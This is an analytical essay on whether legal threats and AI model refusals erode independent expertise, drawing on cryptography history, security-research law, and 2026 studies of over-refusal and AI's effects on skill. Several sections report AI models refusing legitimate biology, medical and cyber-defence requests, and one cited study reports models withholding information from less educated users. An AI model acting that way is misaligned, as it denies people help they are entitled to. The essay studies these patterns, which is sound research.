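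Some of the people who worked on the Dual_EC standard also knew about its problem. According to emails that NIST later released, one of its scientists asked a colleague outside the agency in 2004 where the second point had come from. The colleague answered that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of choosing it, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. In 2005 two cryptographers at Certicom, a Canadian company involved in the standard, applied for a patent that described the weakness and ways to exploit or avoid it. The application was public by 2007 but attracted little notice. None of these people gave a clear public warning before Shumow and Ferguson did.

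Clipper was different because its fault defeated the government's own purpose. Its engineers had good reason to repair the fault if they noticed it, but less reason to announce it. In 1993 five outside cryptographers had examined the chip's secret cipher at officials' invitation and found no significant weakness. Their published review covered the cipher, but Blaze found the fault in the packet that travelled with the call. Approved outsiders can miss a fault if the institution decides which part they examine.

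In these cases, insiders kept quiet when a weakness served their institution. Three cases cannot establish a general rule, especially when they are famous because outsiders succeeded. Any other faults that insiders found and fixed before release would have left little public trace.

The critics worked at Stanford, AT&T and Microsoft, but they count as independent experts in the sense used here because none of them needed permission to analyse a published design. Blaze came closest to depending on permission, since the NSA had supplied his test card.

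### When a company can sue the tester

Companies can threaten legal action against security researchers who look for flaws in their products. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made it illegal to break digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. In 2000 a music industry group offered the public a prize for defeating its new technologies for protecting recordings. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his colleagues defeated several of them and gave up the prize so that they could publish their results. In April 2001 the group warned them that publishing could expose them to a lawsuit under the act, and they withdrew their paper.

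The industry then said it had never intended to sue. Felten asked a court to confirm his right to publish and presented the work that August, but the judge dismissed the case because there was no longer a live dispute, which left the law no clearer for anyone else. The threat had delayed the paper by only four months, but it had succeeded against a professor at a leading university.

For *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues recruited two academics and two independent researchers, all with established reputations, who used the same template to ask 75 companies for permission to test a product. Three other researchers had agreed to help but withdrew, and two of them feared that companies would retaliate.

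| Company's response | Asked by an academic | Asked by an independent researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Gave permission | 13 | 2 |
| Refused | 5 | 0 |
| Replied but never decided, or the exchange broke off | 12 | 4 |
| Did not reply | 8 | 31 |
| Total | 38 | 37 |

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues excluded exchanges they had ended themselves and companies that might never have received the request. Of the remaining companies, 13 of the 33 asked by academics gave permission, compared with 2 of the 20 asked by independent researchers. The difference was statistically significant, but it may not be due to affiliation alone. Fifteen of the academics' 33 companies had a public policy on reporting flaws, compared with 3 of the independents' 20, and companies with a policy seemed more willing to agree. With only two people in each group, personal reputation could also have mattered.

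They then invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists to take a survey, and 110 gave usable answers. About half had feared legal action over their research, 22 per cent had received a legal threat, and two people had been defendants in court. Over 38 per cent agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a particular target. One respondent had kept a flaw secret for a decade.

Only 8 per cent of those invited gave usable answers, and people with a grievance may have been keener to respond, but anyone who had left the field before 2014 would not have been on the lists. The survey only partly supports step 2 of the chain, in which people practise less, because someone who avoids one company's product can keep their skill by testing another's, although the first product then goes unchecked.

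Researchers interviewed more recently described stronger reactions. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States who had experienced legal risk, and eight professionals who support such people. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), a summary of the study, reports that researchers had abandoned projects and avoided whole areas of research. Some stockpiled flaws instead of disclosing them, and a stranger offered one researcher a life-changing sum for such a collection. Because all the researchers had experienced legal risk, the study cannot show how common these reactions are.

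### Exemptions and bug bounties

The law has since become more favourable to security researchers. A temporary exemption to the copyright act has protected some good-faith security research since 2016, and officials have renewed and widened it. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the main federal law against computer intrusion, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith research. In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), Xiao and Sellars judge that the old risks are now better understood and in some respects considerably smaller.

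Much of this protection is easy to withdraw. The copyright exemption comes up for renewal every three years, and the Justice Department can change its policy. That policy also does not stop a company from suing. The researchers in Park and Thomas's study most often named contract law as a source of risk, since a product's terms of service may forbid the tests that would reveal a flaw.

Bug bounties and disclosure policies address that problem more directly. A company that publishes a disclosure policy says what outsiders may test and how to report what they find, and often promises not to sue those who comply. Since 2020 the American government has required its civilian agencies to publish such policies. *Security Research Threats*, a page from a project that promotes these promises, says that companies with well-managed programmes almost never take legal action, but the project is an advocate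 and the page gives no figures.

Bounties can also pay people who have no employer in the field, which gives newcomers a reason to practise. Researchers who work only within such programmes are safer, but they are less independent because the company decides what they can test and may want control over the results. Among the 15 companies that gave permission in 2017, four wanted editorial control over the published findings and two required a confidentiality agreement.

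### Safe harbours for people who test AI

Researchers who test AI systems have asked for similar protection. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) pointed out that AI companies' terms of service often prohibit probing that reveals dangerous behaviour, and that companies can close the accounts of people who try it. They proposed a legal safe harbour, in which companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers from losing their accounts. Independent reviewers would help decide who qualifies for the technical safe harbour, so that companies could not favour friendly researchers. More than 100 people signed an open letter in support.

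Later that year American officials considered extending the copyright exemption to people who test AI models for bias and other harmful output. They declined, largely because the obstacles researchers described came from terms of service and account bans, which the exemption could not remove. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues' *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* called for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and a way to share reports among developers whose models might have the same flaw.

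These proposals would protect someone who gets past a model's refusals to test its safeguards. They would do much less for a security analyst who wants help with an exploit, because a promise not to sue or ban users does not stop the model from refusing. The proposals matter more for oversight of AI companies than for preserving skill in other dual-use fields.

### Why the community survived

Public cryptography survived mainly because legal restrictions never took away the means of practising it. Diffie and Hellman needed only arithmetic to criticise DES, and Shumow and Ferguson needed only an ordinary computer and a published standard. Most of the controls applied to exports, so an American who could not export a program could still write it, test it and teach others how it worked.

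Researchers also kept publishing despite the threats. This let newcomers learn from people they had never met, and made each restriction harder to justify because the information was already public. The law was also inconsistent. In 1994 officials ruled that a cryptography textbook containing complete programs could be exported freely, but a disk holding the same programs needed a licence.

Courts helped the field only later. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that the First Amendment protected source code as speech, in a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, who had wanted to publish an encryption program when he was a graduate student. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, and although the court then decided to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules soon afterwards. By then public cryptography was more than 20 years old, so these rulings cannot explain how it got through its early years. It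 helped in 1977 that no law clearly banned unclassified research and that a university was willing to defend its professor.

Commercial demand did more to expand the field. Banks, telephone companies and software firms needed encryption that the NSA would not provide, so they hired people who understood it and lobbied against the export rules. Even Inman eventually worried more about weak civilian security than about strong civilian codes.

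People whose requests AI models refuse have some of the same advantages. They can still practise computer security on their own machines and publish what they learn, and companies still pay for the skill. But they cannot rely on Bernstein's legal argument, because the First Amendment restrains governments and does not require a private company's model to answer.

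## Tests of how often AI systems refuse legitimate experts

Researchers measure how often AI systems refuse legitimate requests by sending them such requests and counting the refusals. These counts help test step 1 of the chain, that refusals fall on legitimate users outside institutions. They do not show whether expertise is lost, because a refused user may already know the answer or find it elsewhere.

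### Defenders in a student contest

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate prompts from the contest, with replies from three models. The models refused 12.2 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often (19.5 per cent), followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o (10.2 per cent) and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B (6.6 per cent). All three models were released in 2024, so these rates are out of date.

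The models most often refused some of the defenders' most important tasks. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests about system hardening (removing weaknesses before an attacker can use them), 34.3 per cent of those about malware analysis and none about log analysis. They also refused 30.5 per cent of prompts that contained attackers' vocabulary, such as "exploit", and 11.2 per cent of the rest. Students wrote the prompts for different purposes, and some of the tasks were probably riskier than others, although Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning.

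Vocabulary alone predicted the models' refusals poorly. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict refusals and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program that used only the presence of attackers' terms or a claim of authorisation scored 0.57, while one that used a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. The models seem to have reacted to a general resemblance to harmful requests, which defenders can hardly avoid.

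The models refused 21.8 per cent of students' prompts that mentioned authorisation or the contest, compared with 11.6 per cent of the others. A follow-up test with edited prompts suggested that the mention itself caused part of the difference. One explanation Campbell and colleagues offer is that models have learned to associate such claims with attacks, because attackers often make them.

The true refusal rates were probably lower than reported. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals with a program that searched for typical phrases. In a sample of 200 replies, it counted 50 per cent as refusals, while human readers counted 35 per cent. This sample gives no simple way to correct the program's overall figure of 12.2 per cent, because refusals must have been unusually common in it.

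The contest could also have shown whether refusals hurt the defence. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its score, but they do not report the outcome in their results or appendix. Even a clear link would have been hard to interpret, because struggling teams may ask for riskier help. The comparison would also have measured one day's performance, not lasting skill. All the researchers worked for Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers and so benefits from demand for new tests.

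### Refusing often and refusing well

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse the right requests, which a refusal rate alone does not show. It used 47 sets of three protein-design prompts, each set asking for the same kind of work on a benign, a borderline and a dual-use target. The benign target was a human protein, the borderline one came from a dangerous microbe such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use one was a toxin or a protein from an organism under the tightest controls, such as a select agent. The study put each prompt to each of 19 models five times, and a panel of other AI models judged the answers. Overall refusal ranged from 0.1 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6 per cent for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

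To measure how well a model told the prompts apart, they used Youden's J, a statistic from medicine that rates diagnostic tests:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

If a model refuses 80 of 100 dual-use prompts and 5 of 100 benign ones, J is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. A model that refuses every prompt scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that answers every prompt also scores 0, because neither distinguishes dual-use prompts from benign ones. The table applies the formula to six of the models.

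| Model | All prompts refused | Dual-use refused | Benign refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 100.0% | 32.9% | 0.671 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 100.0% | 76.6% | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 17.0% | 3.8% | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.004 |

Llama's low refusal rate extended to harmful requests, so it was not a sign of good judgement. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that openly asked for help making something more harmful, and Llama refused only once in 75 attempts, while the Claude models refused every time. But between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, refusals of benign prompts more than doubled. Refusals of dual-use prompts were already at 100 per cent, so on this test legitimate users lost help without any gain in safety.

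Refusal rates for biologists depended heavily on the task. For human proteins, the four Claude models together refused 10.1 per cent of requests to predict a structure and 83.6 per cent of requests to design an enzyme. Almost all the Claude models' refusals carried the same reason, a reference to safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a provider filter.

J also depends on which requests a model should refuse. The table counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, although those prompts described legitimate research that a vaccine designer might do. Replacing them with the 15 openly harmful prompts raises Gemini's J from 0.13 to 0.92, because Gemini refused 96 per cent of the harmful prompts. Gemini would serve an independent expert on dangerous pathogens better than Grok would, even though Grok has the highest J in both versions. But Gemini gave only partial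 help with 64 per cent of the dual-use prompts, a loss that a refusal rate does not measure.

The prompts came from templates rather than from working scientists, and the paper is inconsistent about what counts as a refusal. It gives DeepSeek R1's refusal rate on benign prompts as 0.4 per cent in one place and 11.9 per cent in another. The researchers all work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and report uneven refusals in their own work, so they had a practical interest in the result, but they published their code and the main set of prompts.

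### Routine research and hidden hazards

Scientists increasingly give AI models whole tasks, with data files and software tools, and a refusal at any step can end the task. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on such work, using 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as a developer of antivenom might. The hazard in the fictional tasks became apparent only when the model analysed an attached file, such as a protein sequence.

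The study tested ten models in 16 combinations of model and surrounding software, running each combination three times per task. The combinations refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the concealed hazards, with Claude Opus models the strictest on both. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than concealed hazards, which would give it a negative J.

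Most of these refusals came from provider filters. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 per cent of routine tasks, and the model refused another 4 per cent. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the filters respond to the wording of a request and miss dangers in the data. They point out that combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. That correlation would also appear if some developers were stricter than others.

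The design of the test also favoured this result. The routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen", while the hazardous tasks were deliberately written to avoid obvious warning signs, so filters that read only the wording were bound to do badly. The comparison shows that such filters can disrupt routine work and still miss hazards, but it doesn't show how often real attackers would hide a hazard this well.

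When Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out, some recognised a few more of the hidden dangers. GPT-5.5 also became stricter with legitimate work, now rejecting 20 per cent of the routine tasks on top of the 40 per cent its filter still blocked. More reasoning may improve detection without reducing over-refusal.

Wintermute and colleagues work mainly for American Wetware and LatchBio, two biotechnology companies, and ran the tests on LatchBio's own platform. Companies that build AI tools for biologists have a reason to want fewer interruptions. But the researchers say that the right level of strictness depends on who is using the system, and they do not claim that an ideal model would accept every routine task.

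### Why the same model gets different scores

*BioTIER* found much less over-refusal. Experts wrote 144 questions that any user should be able to ask, some on ordinary biology and others on the safe parts of risky topics. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98 per cent of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, 76.3 per cent, and most of the questions it refused were close to risky topics. The table compares how often two models refused requests that each test counted as acceptable.

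| Test | Acceptable requests | GPT-5.5 refused | Claude Opus refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BioTIER* | Questions on harmless biology or near a risky topic | About 2% or less | 21.3% (Opus 4.7) |
| Wintermute and colleagues | Analyses based on published research | 44% | Up to 74% (strictest combination) |
| Weidener and colleagues | Protein design with human targets | 57.9% | 76.6% (Opus 4.7) |

The last two tests probably had higher refusal rates mainly because their requests are closer to an expert's daily work. An average refusal rate for all of biology hides the difference between a student who asks how a virus enters a cell, who may rarely be refused, and a protein engineer, who is refused every day.

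*BioTIER* also leaves out the cases that matter most to independent experts. Another 149 of its questions concern sensitive research that, by the test's standard, verified scientists should be able to discuss but the general public should not. A model gains credit for refusing to answer these for an ordinary user, even if that user is a competent virologist without an institution. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, supports stronger safeguards and received some of its funding from AI companies, though it says funders had no role in the work.

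Scores can also go out of date within weeks. SecureBio retested four models in July 2026. On questions that models should refuse to answer for the public, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent since its first test. GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent and Grok 4.20's from 80.2 to 68.0 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.8's was unchanged. Gemini's increase came with a new reliance on provider filters, but it answered almost as many of the harmless questions as before, so stricter filters do not always increase over-refusal.

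### Claude Fable 5 and developers' own figures

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, the newest model in any of these studies, in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. The model refused 1,945 of 6,845 questions from eight medical and biomedical tests, or 28 per cent. More than half of the refusals came from one test, in which it had to suggest diagnoses for patients with rare diseases and refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. On the other seven tests combined, it refused 14.5 per cent of questions.

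These questions were far from weapons research. On a test based on the American medical licensing examination, 92 per cent of Fable's refusals concerned the basic science that students learn before they treat patients. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 each refused at most 0.4 per cent of the questions on every text-only test. When Fable answered, it usually matched or beat those models, so a lack of knowledge does not explain its refusals.

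The 28 per cent figure overstates what a user of the Claude app would have lost. Okonkwo and colleagues sent their questions through the developer interface and found that no weaker model took over when Fable refused. They thought this differed from Anthropic's description, but developers have to set up that fallback themselves. In the app, most of the same questions would probably have gone to Opus 4.8, which answered nearly all the text questions in the study. The researchers also asked each question only once, and exam questions are an imperfect guide to expert work.

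At Fable's launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The rate for biologists could be much higher, because the average covers all users. If 3 per cent of sessions concerned biology and the filter interrupted every one of them, those interruptions would still affect only 3 per cent of all sessions.

Anthropic also doesn't count a blocked harmless question as a false positive if the filter was meant to cover the question's topic. It initially chose a very broad biology filter so that it could release Fable while working on a more precise one. It described improvements in August 2026, after Okonkwo and colleagues' study, so the study's rates may no longer hold.

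There is less evidence on computer security for models this recent. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable handed over to the weaker model in every case on ProgramBench, a programming test, and at varying rates elsewhere. None of these studies covers later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Does it matter who is asking?

Refusals can concentrate expertise in institutions only if they affect people outside institutions more, or if those people find them harder to get around. A high refusal rate alone does not put outsiders at a disadvantage, since a university virologist and a self-employed one may face the same filter.

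Weidener and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of affiliation. In a smaller experiment, they told five models that the user was a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work at a regulated institution. The two Claude models still refused every borderline and dual-use prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of benign prompts rose from 41.7 to 61.7 per cent. The reported margins of error for those two figures overlap (30 to 54 per cent and 49 to 73 per cent), although Weidener and colleagues say they do not and treat the rise as real for that reason. The rise was also measured on only 12 benign prompts, each repeated five times. The evidence that the description did not help with the Claude models is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased refusals.

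In other tests, stating a purpose or setting also did little to prevent refusals. Mentioning their authorisation did not help the students in Campbell and colleagues' test. In a blog post, *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, one researcher found that mentioning safety research made two of four older models refuse a harmless writing task more often. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) found that refusals depended almost entirely on the request, and that the setting in which the model was working, such as a hospital or a power grid, made hardly any difference.

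This is understandable, because anyone can type a false credential. It also means that experts in institutions gain no obvious advantage from telling an ordinary model who they are. Their advantage comes from having accounts that the developer has verified, and none of these experiments tested such accounts.

A user's stated education may affect how AI models respond, even when nobody verifies it. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) varied what models were told about a user's education, command of English and country. All the models performed worse for users with less education or weaker English, and worst for users with both. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users. The gap for users from outside the United States was much smaller if they had more formal education. If newer models still behave this way, self-taught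 experts could receive less help than graduates who ask the same question. But the study used models from 2024 and did not focus on dual-use work.

*Behavioral Coherence* (2025) is less relevant because it asked a small Llama model to play people in a survey about abortion, not to help them. The model refused 61.2 per cent of prompts about people who had not finished high school, compared with 4.2 per cent for people with some college education. Some refusals cited the person being a minor as a reason, so age may explain part of the gap.

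Language is a rough stand-in for country. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on medical questions in nine languages, with 400 answers per language from each model. GPT-4o refused eight times in Zulu (2.0 per cent), compared with 0.44 per cent overall. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 per cent overall. These differences are too small to exclude many people, though ordinary medical questions are less likely to trigger a safeguard than questions about virology or exploit development.

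Profession and social position have received less attention. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examined how 15 personas affected mistaken refusals in 16 open-weight models, but did not include age or socioeconomic status. Weidener and colleagues found no clear link between refusals and the region where a model's developer is based, but this comparison does not measure how a model treats users from different countries.

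A direct test of step 1 would send the same dual-use requests from ordinary accounts and from accounts with vetted access, then compare refusals and answer quality. It would also need to include independent experts who applied for access and didn't get it. Without such a test, the evidence that outsiders face more refusals comes mainly from developers' published rules on who may apply.

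## Experiments on what AI help does to human skill

When an AI refuses a request, the user misses a chance to become more skilled if the answer would have taught them something, but may end up better practised if the AI would have done the work for them. Trials that compare people with and without AI help give some idea of which outcome is more likely, although none tested refusal. Their comparison groups had no AI at all, whereas a refused user can usually still get AI help with other parts of the job.

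### Novices in the laboratory

In 2025 Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners at the laboratory bench. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to complete tasks that model how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and participants could read online forums but not post on them. The models ran without safety classifiers, so provider filters did not affect the results.

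The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so. There were too few successes to tell whether AI helped or hindered. AI users could have been anywhere from a quarter as likely to succeed as internet users to 2.6 times as likely (95 per cent confidence interval). The organisers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without.

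The other results point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

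Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration conveys sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text does. That fits what Collins found about lasers. But more than half of the internet group managed cell culture without a mentor, even though the organisers had expected it to be difficult because people usually learn it from one.

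Some of the failures had little to do with hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17, which is a computational task. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several extra fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent implied by the original figures.

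That is an upper estimate, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. No one appears to have run a comparable trial with those models, so the best evidence on bench work concerns models well over a year old.

Eight weeks is also too short to test the skills that take longest to learn. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, estimate in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days or weeks and common protocols in weeks or months, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They base these estimates on their own laboratory experience. If these estimates are about right, the Active Site trial measured the skills that are easiest to replace, and did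 not measure the expert judgement that disappears when a community stops training successors.

### Novices at a computer

AI made a much larger difference to written and computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) on eight sets of biology problems that took up to 13 hours. Experts using the internet but no AI had also taken four of the tests, and novices with AI outscored them on three.

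The study had only 57 participants. The researchers randomly assigned the 47 with scientific backgrounds, while the other ten alternated between working with and without AI. Readers also can't tell from a ratio how many answers were right. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* gives the accuracy as about 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it, which suggests that AI users still got most answers wrong. Those rounded figures imply a ratio closer to 3.4.

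The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Much of the gain evidently came from the model, and some participants made its answers worse. The study did not test the novices afterwards without AI, so it measured how much AI improved their performance but not whether they gained expertise. The Active Site trial has the same limitation because its AI group had access to models until the end.

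Refusals also did little to hinder these novices. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work. The trial used models from 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with its much broader biology filter.

### What a refusal costs and what it prevents

If AI teaches little hands-on skill, a beginner at the bench loses little when it refuses to help, and for the same reason the refusal prevents little misuse. If newer models teach bench work better, refusals prevent more misuse but also deprive legitimate learners of more. A developer who justifies strict filters by pointing to large uplift therefore concedes that the filters withhold something valuable from honest users. Likewise, a critic who says that AI cannot teach anyone to make a virus weakens the claim that refusals are shrinking public expertise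 in virology.

An attacker needs a result once and has no reason to care about learning, so an assistant that does the work can be very useful to them while teaching nothing to a student who needs lasting skill.

Trials with novices may also understate what independent experts lose. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A self-employed virologist is closer to that group than to the undergraduates in the Active Site trial.

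### AI that explains and AI that does the work

Whether AI builds or weakens skill seems to depend mostly on what people ask it to do. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practising mathematics. One group used an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4. Another used a version that followed teachers' instructions to give hints rather than full solutions. A third had only notes and a textbook.

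During practice, the students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those with no AI, and the students with the hint-giving version scored 127 per cent higher. On a later exam without AI, the ordinary chatbot's users scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised without it, while users of the hint-giving version did about as well as those students. A refusal to solve the practice problems would therefore not have reduced these students' skill, and would have improved it for some of them. But they had a teacher, a textbook and a fixed course, which many self-taught security researchers lack.

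Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test with 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience. The participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

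The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own. This matters for computer security, where much of the work is finding faults in other people's code.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
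|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

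The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33 per cent on the quiz, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69 per cent, slightly above the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who were keener to learn may have asked better questions. Some of the groups are also very small. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it could not measure what anyone remembered a month later.

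A Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues from November 2026 found the same broad pattern across many more studies. Of the 1,686 papers on AI in education that they searched, only 52 could test cause and effect. AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand new material than when they used it to produce their work, though neither use helped consistently. Most of the 1,686 papers are preprints, and the review found no evidence on whether gains last beyond the short term. In some American studies, the gains lasted between three days and a week.

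One study in the review, Rismanchian and colleagues (2026), comes close to testing refusal, though it was not designed to. It examined an American mathematics platform where some problems were text, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, and others were graphs, which they could not. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and did relatively worse on them in supervised tests. The difficulty of pasting graphs seems to have worked like a refusal, making students do the practice themselves. However, text and graph problems may also have differed in other ways that changed over the same period.

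AI designed for teaching has had better results. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, found that tools shaped by the students' own instructors improved learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone, where some classes used a guided-learning feature of Google's Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Walker and colleagues list this trial among the studies that found immediate gains.

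These findings support the hypothesis that refusals preserve skill, but only when the AI would otherwise have done the work. When the AI would have explained something, a refusal removes the kind of help that most often improves learning. A provider filter that blocks a whole topic blocks both kinds of help. Letting explanations through would do less harm to learners, but in virology or exploit development a good explanation may also be what an attacker needs.

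### Who learns less when AI is available

Even when AI refuses nothing, it may affect people outside institutions differently from people inside them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website that enforces no limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Among users who had not been on teams for two elite international contests, those whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. The paper found no such link among users who had been on those teams.

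This could mean that elite contests select people who use AI to practise more. It could also mean that people who had stopped improving turned to AI. In either case, unrestricted help may widen the gap between an elite and everyone else, which makes it harder to attribute a later gap to refusals.

None of this proves that AI is eroding skill across society. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale, while AI companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people but do not show whether they learned anything.

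### Endoscopists before and after AI

Students and programmers using a new library are still learning a skill. Most of the evidence on people who are already skilled comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before AI arrived and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in the kind of patients or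 the season could explain part of the drop.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It used a slightly different measure, the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

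| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, they did about as well after it was removed as before they had it. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian result therefore makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely among these doctors, but a smaller loss would fit both studies.

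The Norwegian trial was not randomised either, and every doctor went through the phases in the same order. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The two studies also tested different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, so they may have come to expect its help, while the Norwegian doctors knew they no longer had it.

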